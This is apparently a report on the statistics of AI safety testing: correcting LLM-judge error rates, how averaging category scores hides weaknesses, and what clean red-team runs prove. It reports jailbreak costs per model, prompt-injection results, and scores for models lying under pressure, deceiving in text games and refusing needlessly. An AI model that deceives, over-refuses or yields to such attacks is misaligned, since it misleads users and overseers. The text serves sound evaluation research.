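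true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems that scored 0.46 and 0.60, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal the true rate of 0.5. But if a tester measured the judge's error rates only on the first system and used them for both, the second system's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, and the false difference between the systems would be larger than before the correction.

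*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

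Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from about −64 to +53 points. A different method starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the result. It put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues also want error rates for each attack method, because some methods produce odd responses that cause judges to make errors.

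In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels give a confidence interval narrower than 10 points with unlimited test prompts. The observed rate in that example is 30 percent, which corresponds to a true rate of zero, so the interval cannot extend below zero. For an observed rate of 50 percent with the same judge, their formula gives an interval about 20 points wide.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests looking for several flagged responses to a prompt before concluding that an attack worked. It also offers a set of 41 harmful behaviours that judges assess more consistently, which raises their average accuracy to 70 percent. Using this set makes the scores more reliable but narrows what the test covers, and it could exclude behaviours such as subtle manipulation. Storing every raw response, as Berriche and colleagues recommend, doesn't narrow the test and lets others apply a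 new judge or scoring rule later.

None of these formulas can settle what counts as manipulation. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the correct label or have a procedure for resolving disagreements. If two annotators have different standards, the correction gives a different "true rate" for each.

The sample that people label must also include responses that the judge passed. Checking only flagged responses can reveal false alarms but not missed failures. If a system scores 100, no responses were flagged, so people have to read the passed responses to find out whether the judge missed any failures.

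## How category scores are averaged and what the average hides

Even if every category score is sound, a tester who wants a total must decide how much each category counts. The online shop's assistant scored 92.5 for hallucination, 100 for spam and 80 for manipulation, which gave 90.8 as a plain average and 83.5 with all prompts pooled. In both totals, a good spam score makes up for a poor manipulation score. A point for spam counts as much as a point for manipulation in the plain average, but only a fifteenth as much in the pooled total, because the suite had 10 spam prompts and 150 manipulation prompts.

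### Rules for combining scores

| Rule | Calculation | Can strength in one category make up for weakness in another? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | Add the category scores and divide by their number | Yes, point for point |
| Pooled cases | Divide all passes by all test cases | Yes, but categories with more prompts count for more |
| Prevalence or severity weights | Multiply each failure rate by how often such requests occur, how much harm a failure does, or both, then add | Yes, at a rate that depends on the estimates |
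| Geometric mean | Multiply the n scores and take the nth root | Partly; low scores count for more, and a single zero makes the total zero |
| Harmonic mean | Divide n by the sum of 1/score | Partly, and less than with the geometric mean |
| Lowest score | Report only the worst category | No |
| Grades | Sort a score into bands | Depends on the score behind the grade |

Equal weights are common because they are easy to explain. Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI*, a vendor's ranking for companies choosing a model, averages resistance to malicious prompts, data protection and factual accuracy. It gave GPT-5 a score of 83 out of 100. That average could come from three scores of 83, or from two perfect scores and a 49.

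HiveTrace's *Methodology*, which explains a leaderboard for content filters, instead uses the harmonic mean of the share of safe content that a filter lets through and the share of harmful content that it catches. A filter that blocks everything scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its plain average would be 0.5, but its harmonic mean is 0. HiveTrace combines related test sets the same way so that easy ones cannot hide a poor result.

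### HELM Safety in November 2025

*HELM Safety*, a suite from Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University, gives equal weight to five tests. HarmBench contains harmful requests, including one for an email that persuades a named person to click a link. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. Anthropic Red Team reuses the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

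The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved these results on 3 November 2025. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column is a recalculation.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average | Without HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
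| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Grok-4 scored at least 0.92 on four tests but 0.40 on HarmBench. A reader who saw only its average of 0.84 could miss this serious weakness and expect the model to be slightly worse than GPT-5 at everything.

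Omitting HarmBench would have completely hidden Grok-4's low score on it. Grok-4's average would have been 0.95, and its gap to GPT-5 would have shrunk from 0.14 to 0.04. All six models would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.98, and readers could not have told from those averages that a test was missing.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *HarmBench*, HELM Safety also leaves out the 16 attack methods that the original test uses to disguise requests, and instead puts each request to the model directly. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried one kind of automated attack on nine older models, scores fell by an average of 26 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 0.98 to 0.88 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.63 to 0.28. GPT-5's 0.98 is therefore good evidence of how it handles plain requests, but much weaker evidence of how it handles disguised ones.

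Grok-4 looked far worse on HELM AIR, another Stanford suite. It measures how often models refuse requests in 314 risk categories based on regulations and company policies. In results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved on the same day, Grok-4 averaged 0.40 and GPT-5 averaged 0.93.

The next table applies five of the rules to the HELM Safety scores. The pooled row weights each test by the full size of its dataset.

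| Rule | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Pooled cases | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Lowest score | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Pooling nearly erases Grok-4's weakness because BBQ has 58,492 questions and HarmBench has only 321, or 0.3 percent of all items. It also puts Claude ahead of GPT-5. HELM runs only some of the items (995 of the 38,961 red-team attacks, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* shows). Pooling just those would give different figures, but the weights would still depend on how many prompts somebody happened to write.

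If Grok-4's HarmBench score had been 0.20 instead of 0.40, the plain average would have fallen by 0.04, the geometric mean by 0.10 and the pooled score by less than 0.001. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to a low score than the geometric mean, but even a harmonic mean of 0.74 does not reveal that one of the scores was 0.40.

An average can also hide a single failure. Kaiyom and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send money, although they refused every other request in SimpleSafetyTests. One complete failure in 100 requests lowers that test's score by 0.01 and the five-test average by 0.002, so a buyer worried about spam would hardly notice it in the scores.

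### The table in May 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a newer version of the table, retrieved on 31 May 2026:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Printed average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
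| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Gemini's printed average leaves out its score of 0.00 on BBQ, and would be 0.70 with all five tests included. Random guessing among BBQ's three answers would give about 0.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96, so the zero is probably a technical fault like those Berriche and colleagues found in other benchmarks. Leaving out a faulty result is reasonable, but the table doesn't note the omission. Mistral's 0.14 is also below what guessing would give, but is included in its average.

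Gemini and Grok 4.3 tie at 0.87 only because Grok's average includes BBQ and Gemini's does not. Grok leads 0.87 to 0.70 if both averages include BBQ, and 0.94 to 0.87 if neither does.

The Future of Life Institute's newer HELM AIR results contain another error. They list Gemini's average as 0.77, although its four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average cannot be lower than its lowest score, however the scores are weighted. Readers can find such errors only when the category scores appear beside the average.

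The averages also hide large changes between versions. From Grok-4 to Grok 4.3, the HarmBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.91 and the BBQ score fell from 0.94 to 0.63, but the average only rose from 0.84 to 0.87. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 0.01 apart on average but have different weaknesses. GLM had a perfect score on BBQ but scored 0.46 on XSTest, where DeepSeek scored 0.90. XSTest includes both harmless and harmful requests, so GLM's 0.46 could come from refusing harmless ones, helping with harmful ones, or both.

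### Weighting by how often requests occur

In a plain average, a category that comes up once in a million conversations can count as much as one that comes up every minute. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose correcting for this:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. The result estimates how often, among all requests, someone makes a harmful request of that kind and the model doesn't refuse. Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last two columns give unrefused harmful requests per 100,000 requests of any kind, first as published and then recomputed from the formula:

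| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence (percent) | Published | Recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79 | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93 | 120 | 901 |

Two published rows do not follow from the formula. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 1.5 × 10⁻³, not the published 1.15 × 10⁻². For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 9.0 × 10⁻³, not 1.2 × 10⁻³. Swapping the two prevalence figures reproduces the published results exactly, so they were almost certainly swapped by mistake. The correction reverses the order of the two categories and agrees with the paper's appendix, which describes sexual content as the more frequent problem.

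The corrected figures support the paper's argument. The refusal rates differ by less than 0.2, but the estimated frequencies range from 1 to about 900 per 100,000.

Prevalence is hard to estimate, though. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical, and people ask a bank's chatbot for different things than they ask a companion app. The benchmark's prompts may also be harder or easier to refuse than real requests in the same category. Prevalence can also change once people learn about a weakness. If a model becomes known for writing good phishing emails, fraudsters will ask it for more of them, so last year's prevalence would understate the problem.

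This weighting can make hallucination dominate the average, because ordinary factual questions are so common. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations with the shop's assistant, 970 involve factual questions, 10 involve spam and 20 involve manipulation. At the suite's failure rates, the shop should expect about 73 hallucinations, no spam and 4 manipulation failures. The weighted score is 92.3, nearly the same as the hallucination score, and even a very bad manipulation score would barely change it.

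### Weighting by severity

Rare failures can still do the most harm. If one manipulation failure in the shop example does as much damage as 50 wrong answers about guarantees, the 4 manipulation failures account for 73 percent of the expected harm. But the shop would have to justify the weight of 50, and few benchmarks provide a basis for choosing one. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels.

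In a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues took severity levels from a clinical assessment tool. Experts helped them convert its four levels, 0 to 3, into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a case at level 3 counts ten times as much as one at level 1. The researchers estimated a monthly "burden" of potential harm from the severity of the scenarios, the quality of the responses and the number of teenagers likely to use each chatbot.

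For the most serious scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time, but GPT's estimated burden was about 14 times as large, mainly because the researchers assigned ChatGPT 59 percent of use and Claude 3 percent. A health agency could use the burden to decide which company to contact first. The failure rates are more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot, because the number of other users doesn't change the risk to one child.

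Money is another possible measure of severity. Yu and colleagues estimate a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright violations by multiplying five factors: a failure rate of 0.6 percent, a prevalence of 1 percent, a 0.2 percent chance of legal action, about 3.6 million requests a year and damages of $31,591. The product is roughly $14,000, which they round to $10,000.

That is probably too low as an average loss, because the damages figure is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives rare, enormous awards little influence. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary mean is about 13 times higher. They present the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows how much a severity-weighted total can depend on the choice of mean.

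### When only the weakest point matters

Averages make most sense when requests aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. A customer asking about a kettle isn't looking for the subject on which the assistant is least reliable, but an attacker is, and can also switch to another model.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built its leaderboard around this problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance.

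In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000 for each model. Finding one cost less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber threats alone. The average for the four models is therefore more than $7,000, but an attacker who can choose among them and is interested only in cyber threats needs just $24. FAR.AI concludes that the group's safety depends heavily on its weakest model.

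These costs assume a low-effort attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise led to ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for models on which the search found nothing.

A worst-score rule, like the one NIST used for its three applications, is sensitive to chance. Suppose a suite has 12 categories with 20 prompts each, and the model's true pass rate is 95 percent in all of them. There is a 61 percent chance that at least one category will score 85 percent or lower. Adding more categories tends to lower the worst score, even if the model is equally good at all of them.

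### Grades

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that grades chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Each system gets an overall grade, meant for non-experts, and a separate grade for each of 12 hazards, because some weaknesses matter more in some applications than in others. The hazards include violent and nonviolent crimes, privacy, defamation and unqualified specialist advice. Hallucination and manipulation of users are not among the 12, so an Excellent grade would be little evidence about either.

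Letter grades make small differences in total score look less important, except at the boundary between two grades. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a preliminary ranking from 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A for a total of 81 and Claude Opus 4.6 a B for 79. GPT-5.4 Mini also gets a B, with 74. The totals match the plain average of three scores, and all three models have 100 on one of them, which raises their totals without separating the models. Sonnet's other two scores, 74 and 68, average 71.

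The Future of Life Institute's overall grades cover much more than models. Seven experts grade each company in six domains, such as governance and information sharing, and decide for themselves how much weight to give the evidence. Alibaba had the highest HELM Safety average in May 2026 and still received a D−, partly because it had published no safety framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify that a model performs safely in production. A buyer can learn about the vendor from them but can't estimate how often its chatbot will mislead a customer.

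### Keeping the scores apart

Scale AI's FORTRESS reports risk and needless refusal separately. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for the judge. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

| Model | Risk | Needless refusal | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 17.9 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 13.4 |
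| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 39.1 |

A plain average of the risk and needless-refusal scores, which the benchmark does not use, would rank o1 best of the four models. Claude would overtake o1 if a point of risk counted at least 2.2 times as much as a point of needless refusal. A biology teacher and a security agency could reasonably disagree about whether risk should count that much, and separate scores let each decide.

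Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker likewise keeps its 17 benchmarks separate, and different models lead on different ones. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard does publish an average, but its six tests show a similar pattern. The *AI Safety Index* reproduces these results from May 2026, where lower is better throughout:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Qwen3.6 Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
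| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on agents, including prompt injection | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | not given | 68.0 |
| Hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Poorly calibrated confidence | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 66.3 | 50.3 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 38.5 | 53.8 |
| Deception in text games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 60.1 | 55.7 |
| Wanton harm in text games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
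| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 56.3 | 57.7 |

Claude had the best average, but GPT-5.5 did better on three of the tests closest to manipulation: attacks on agents, lying under pressure and deception in games. Grok 4.3 had the third-best average of the eight models despite scoring 90.1 for attacks on agents, a score that would matter to a company choosing an assistant to read its email.

Qwen's ranking also depends on a missing score. Its average is slightly better than Gemini's, but it has no score for attacks on agents. On the five tests with scores for both models, Gemini is ahead, 55.6 to 56.3.

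An average can hide hallucination results in the same way. TrustLLM, another suite in the *AI Safety Index*, combines truthfulness with safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Mistral Large had the lowest total of the eight models, 0.50, but the second-highest truthfulness score, 0.51, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.52. The truthfulness scores are close together, so they are weak evidence that Mistral's model is especially truthful, but the difference between its two ranks is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of truthfulness.

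### The case for a single number

Many buyers don't have time to compare 17 benchmarks and may not know which ones matter to them. A small firm that would otherwise choose by price or reputation could choose better with even a crude total. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar reason for their overall grades, which they intend for non-experts. Regulators and public purchasers also need rules they can apply consistently. FAR.AI suggests that governments buying AI systems could require its minimum standard, a list of attacks that a model should withstand.

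An average score also makes it easier to follow progress and compare developers publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* used its six-test average to call Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time. Companies have a reason to improve their place in such a ranking, and few journalists would report a table of six results in which three different models came first.

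A company can improve its average by working on whichever category is easiest. A steady total can also hide large changes, as Grok's HELM results show. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 33.6 on the dashboard and Opus 4.7 averaged 34.8. Those averages don't show whether the newer model became slightly worse in every category or much worse in one and better in another.

Purchasers who want a simple rule can set a minimum score for each category instead of using an average. In November 2025, a rule requiring a HELM Safety average of at least 0.90 would have admitted four of the six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which scored only about 0.65 on HarmBench. A rule requiring at least 0.90 on every test would have admitted only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A law firm could set a higher minimum for hallucination, and an email provider could set higher ones for spam and prompt injection.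 Each category would then need enough test cases that a model is unlikely to pass or fail by luck.

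## What a clean result says about rare and untested failures

The online shop's assistant scored 100 for spam on only 10 prompts. An assistant that helped with one spam request in five would still pass all 10 about 11 percent of the time.

### The highest rate that fits zero failures

If a system fails each of n independent tests with probability p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance, a tester solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

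p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound (percent) | 3/n (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 520 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A test that finds no failures gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were above that bound, fewer than 5 percent of tests of the same size would find no failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. If SPLX's perfect trustworthiness score for GPT-5 came from about 60 cases, as the weights suggest, the bound is 4.9 percent.

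A system that fails once in 50 tests scores 98 instead of 100, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 5.8 to 9.1 percent. Two systems with these scores could easily be equally good.

A large suite gives weak bounds once the tester splits it into categories. If a system passes all 1,000 prompts, the bound for the suite as a whole is 0.30 percent. With 20 categories of 50 prompts each, the bound for any one category is 5.8 percent. These figures are consistent because a system that fails 6 percent of phishing requests and nothing else has an overall failure rate of 0.3 percent. A buyer who wants 95 percent confidence in all 20 bounds at once has to accept a bound of 11.3 percent for each. Reaching 0.30 percent in every category would take 20,000 prompts.

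The formula also assumes a judge that catches every failure. With a judge that catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

### Many prompts from one template

Testers often write a template, such as a request for a message that appears to come from a bank, and produce dozens of prompts by changing the names and details. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds little information. In the extreme case, every version of a template gets the same result, so 50 prompts from 5 templates amount to only 5 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 45 percent instead of 5.8 percent.

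Real suites fall somewhere in between. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if the versions behave independently and 1 if they always agree. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example with families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

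Kaur warns against putting 153 directly into the upper-bound formula, because the design effect is only an approximation based on variance. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, gives a bound of about 1.2 percent in this example. That is still about twice the bound of 0.57 percent for 520 independent prompts.

If the near-duplicates in AdvBench always had the same result, a clean run on its 520 prompts would amount to 58 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.0 percent.

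Repeated responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur describes a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not publish how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number is between 4 and 20, and the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, is between 0.24 and 1.2 percent.

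### How far a clean result should change the odds

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's opinion of a system. The method compares the hypothesis that the system fails at a worrying rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction.

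The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying hypothesis by Λ gives the new odds, so a Λ of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. If the worrying failure rate is 1 percent and the alternative is 0.5 percent, Λ for 520 clean prompts is 0.073, which lowers the chance of the worrying rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. The same number of clean prompts is weaker evidence about rarer failures. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

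A tester can also choose the likelihood ratio in advance, call it τ, and solve for the number of prompts:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Kaur's results for r = 0.5 are:

| What a clean result should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave a system with this rate under a 5% chance of passing everything | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
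| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A regulator can choose τ by comparing the harm of an unsafe release with the harm of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers the unsafe release 100 times as harmful should ask for the bottom row.

Hallucination is usually common enough to show up in a small test. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 with reasoning made a major factual error in 4.8 percent of responses, so a few hundred responses without one would be strong evidence of an improvement. Severe manipulation may be much rarer. Sharma and colleagues found severe disempowerment potential in 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At those rates, a tester would need about 3,900 ordinary conversations for beliefs and 18,000 for actions before a run with no failures became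 unlikely.

Detecting a difference between two systems takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6 percent. A test suite may therefore be large enough to show that a system's failure rate is probably below 1 percent but too small to show which of two systems is safer.

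### Failures too rare for any benchmark

A tester can also run only a limited number of prompts. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent prompts and requires only that the result halve the odds. At r = 0.5, even a perfect result within that limit can meet this standard only for failure rates above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. If the standard is dividing the odds by 100, the boundary rises to about one in 11,000.

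A failure can be too rare to test for and still happen often. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000, it fails 100 times a day.

If a category's rate might be below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, has a rate that low. Nobody has measured these rates well.

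### A clean sheet against one failure

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this happens when the worrying rate is above about 0.13 percent. The table gives the factor by which each result multiplies the odds of the worrying rate:

| Worrying rate | Expected failures at that rate | No failures | One failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
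| 1% | 5.2 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 1.04 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At 0.2 percent, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.59, while one failure raises them only slightly. At 0.01 percent, a clean result barely changes the odds, but one failure nearly doubles them.

The rows for 1 and 0.5 percent need more care. Kaur describes a clean result at 1 percent as carrying 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure, but both results favour the acceptable rate, because a system with the worrying rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A single failure points to the worrying rate, and a clean result outweighs it, only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

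This comparison is about how often a system fails. If a buyer wants to know whether a model can write a convincing phishing email at all, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive, while hundreds of refusals are weak evidence that it can't.

### Unsuccessful attacks by experts

The same formula works for human red-teamers and automated attackers if p and rp stand for the chances that an attack succeeds against an unsafe and an acceptable system, respectively. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against unsafe systems and 10 percent against acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much at a worrying rate of 0.1 percent.

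If an attack campaign would succeed against 90 percent of models with a weakness and 90 percent of acceptable models, its failure against a new model is no evidence that the model is acceptable. A published attack success rate is therefore not enough to interpret a clean result. The tester also has to try the attack on a model known to have the weakness and estimate how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. Developers often have reference models for these tests, but Kaur finds that almost none publish the results.

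An expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply has run one campaign, so the sample size is 1. Counting every message as a separate test would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Kaur presents the mathematics as elementary. The bound for zero failures goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and the new part is applying the mathematics to red-team suites. Kaur assumes the failure rates in the calculations, and the eight suites examined measure different things. One of them, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test for needless refusals.

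The number of prompts needed depends heavily on r. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the worrying rate instead of half, dividing the odds by 10 at a worrying rate of 1 percent takes 255 prompts instead of 458. The limit of 100,000 prompts also depends on an assumed budget, and a developer with cheap automated tests could exceed it. But many of those prompts might be near-duplicates, and the formula applies only to independent ones. Kaur concedes that an adaptive search might find rare failures with fewer attempts than the theory requires, and considers this the most important open question.

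### Requests that the suite never made

These calculations apply only to requests like those in the suite. Kaur calls the mix of test prompts Q and the mix of requests in real use P. Suppose a system fails on every request of a certain kind and on nothing else. If such requests make up almost none of Q and almost all of P, the system will pass the test but fail on nearly every request in real use. Drawing more prompts from Q would not correct this mismatch.

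In a hypothetical example, the shop's assistant passes 520 independent prompts in English, but a tenth of its customers write in Polish. Its overall failure rate is

0.9 × English rate + 0.1 × Polish rate

The English rate has an upper bound of 0.57 percent. The Polish rate could be anything up to 100 percent, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.5 percent. Another 10,000 clean prompts in English would lower that only to 10.03 percent, while 50 clean prompts in Polish would lower it to 1.1 percent. (The English and Polish bounds hold together with about 90 percent confidence.)

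Some of the assistant's good behaviour in English would probably carry over to Polish, but that needs its own evidence. In Stanford HAI's news test, for example, chatbots were less accurate on questions from the BBC's Hindi service than on the rest.

The chance of at least one failure also grows with the length of a conversation. If the assistant has a 0.57 percent chance of failing in every reply, it has a 10.9 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 replies. This assumes that the replies are independent and that the assistant does not get worse during the conversation. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often than single prompts against most models. If the shop then gives the assistant a tool for sending emails, the old score does not measure whom it will write to.

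Even extensive testing can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured.

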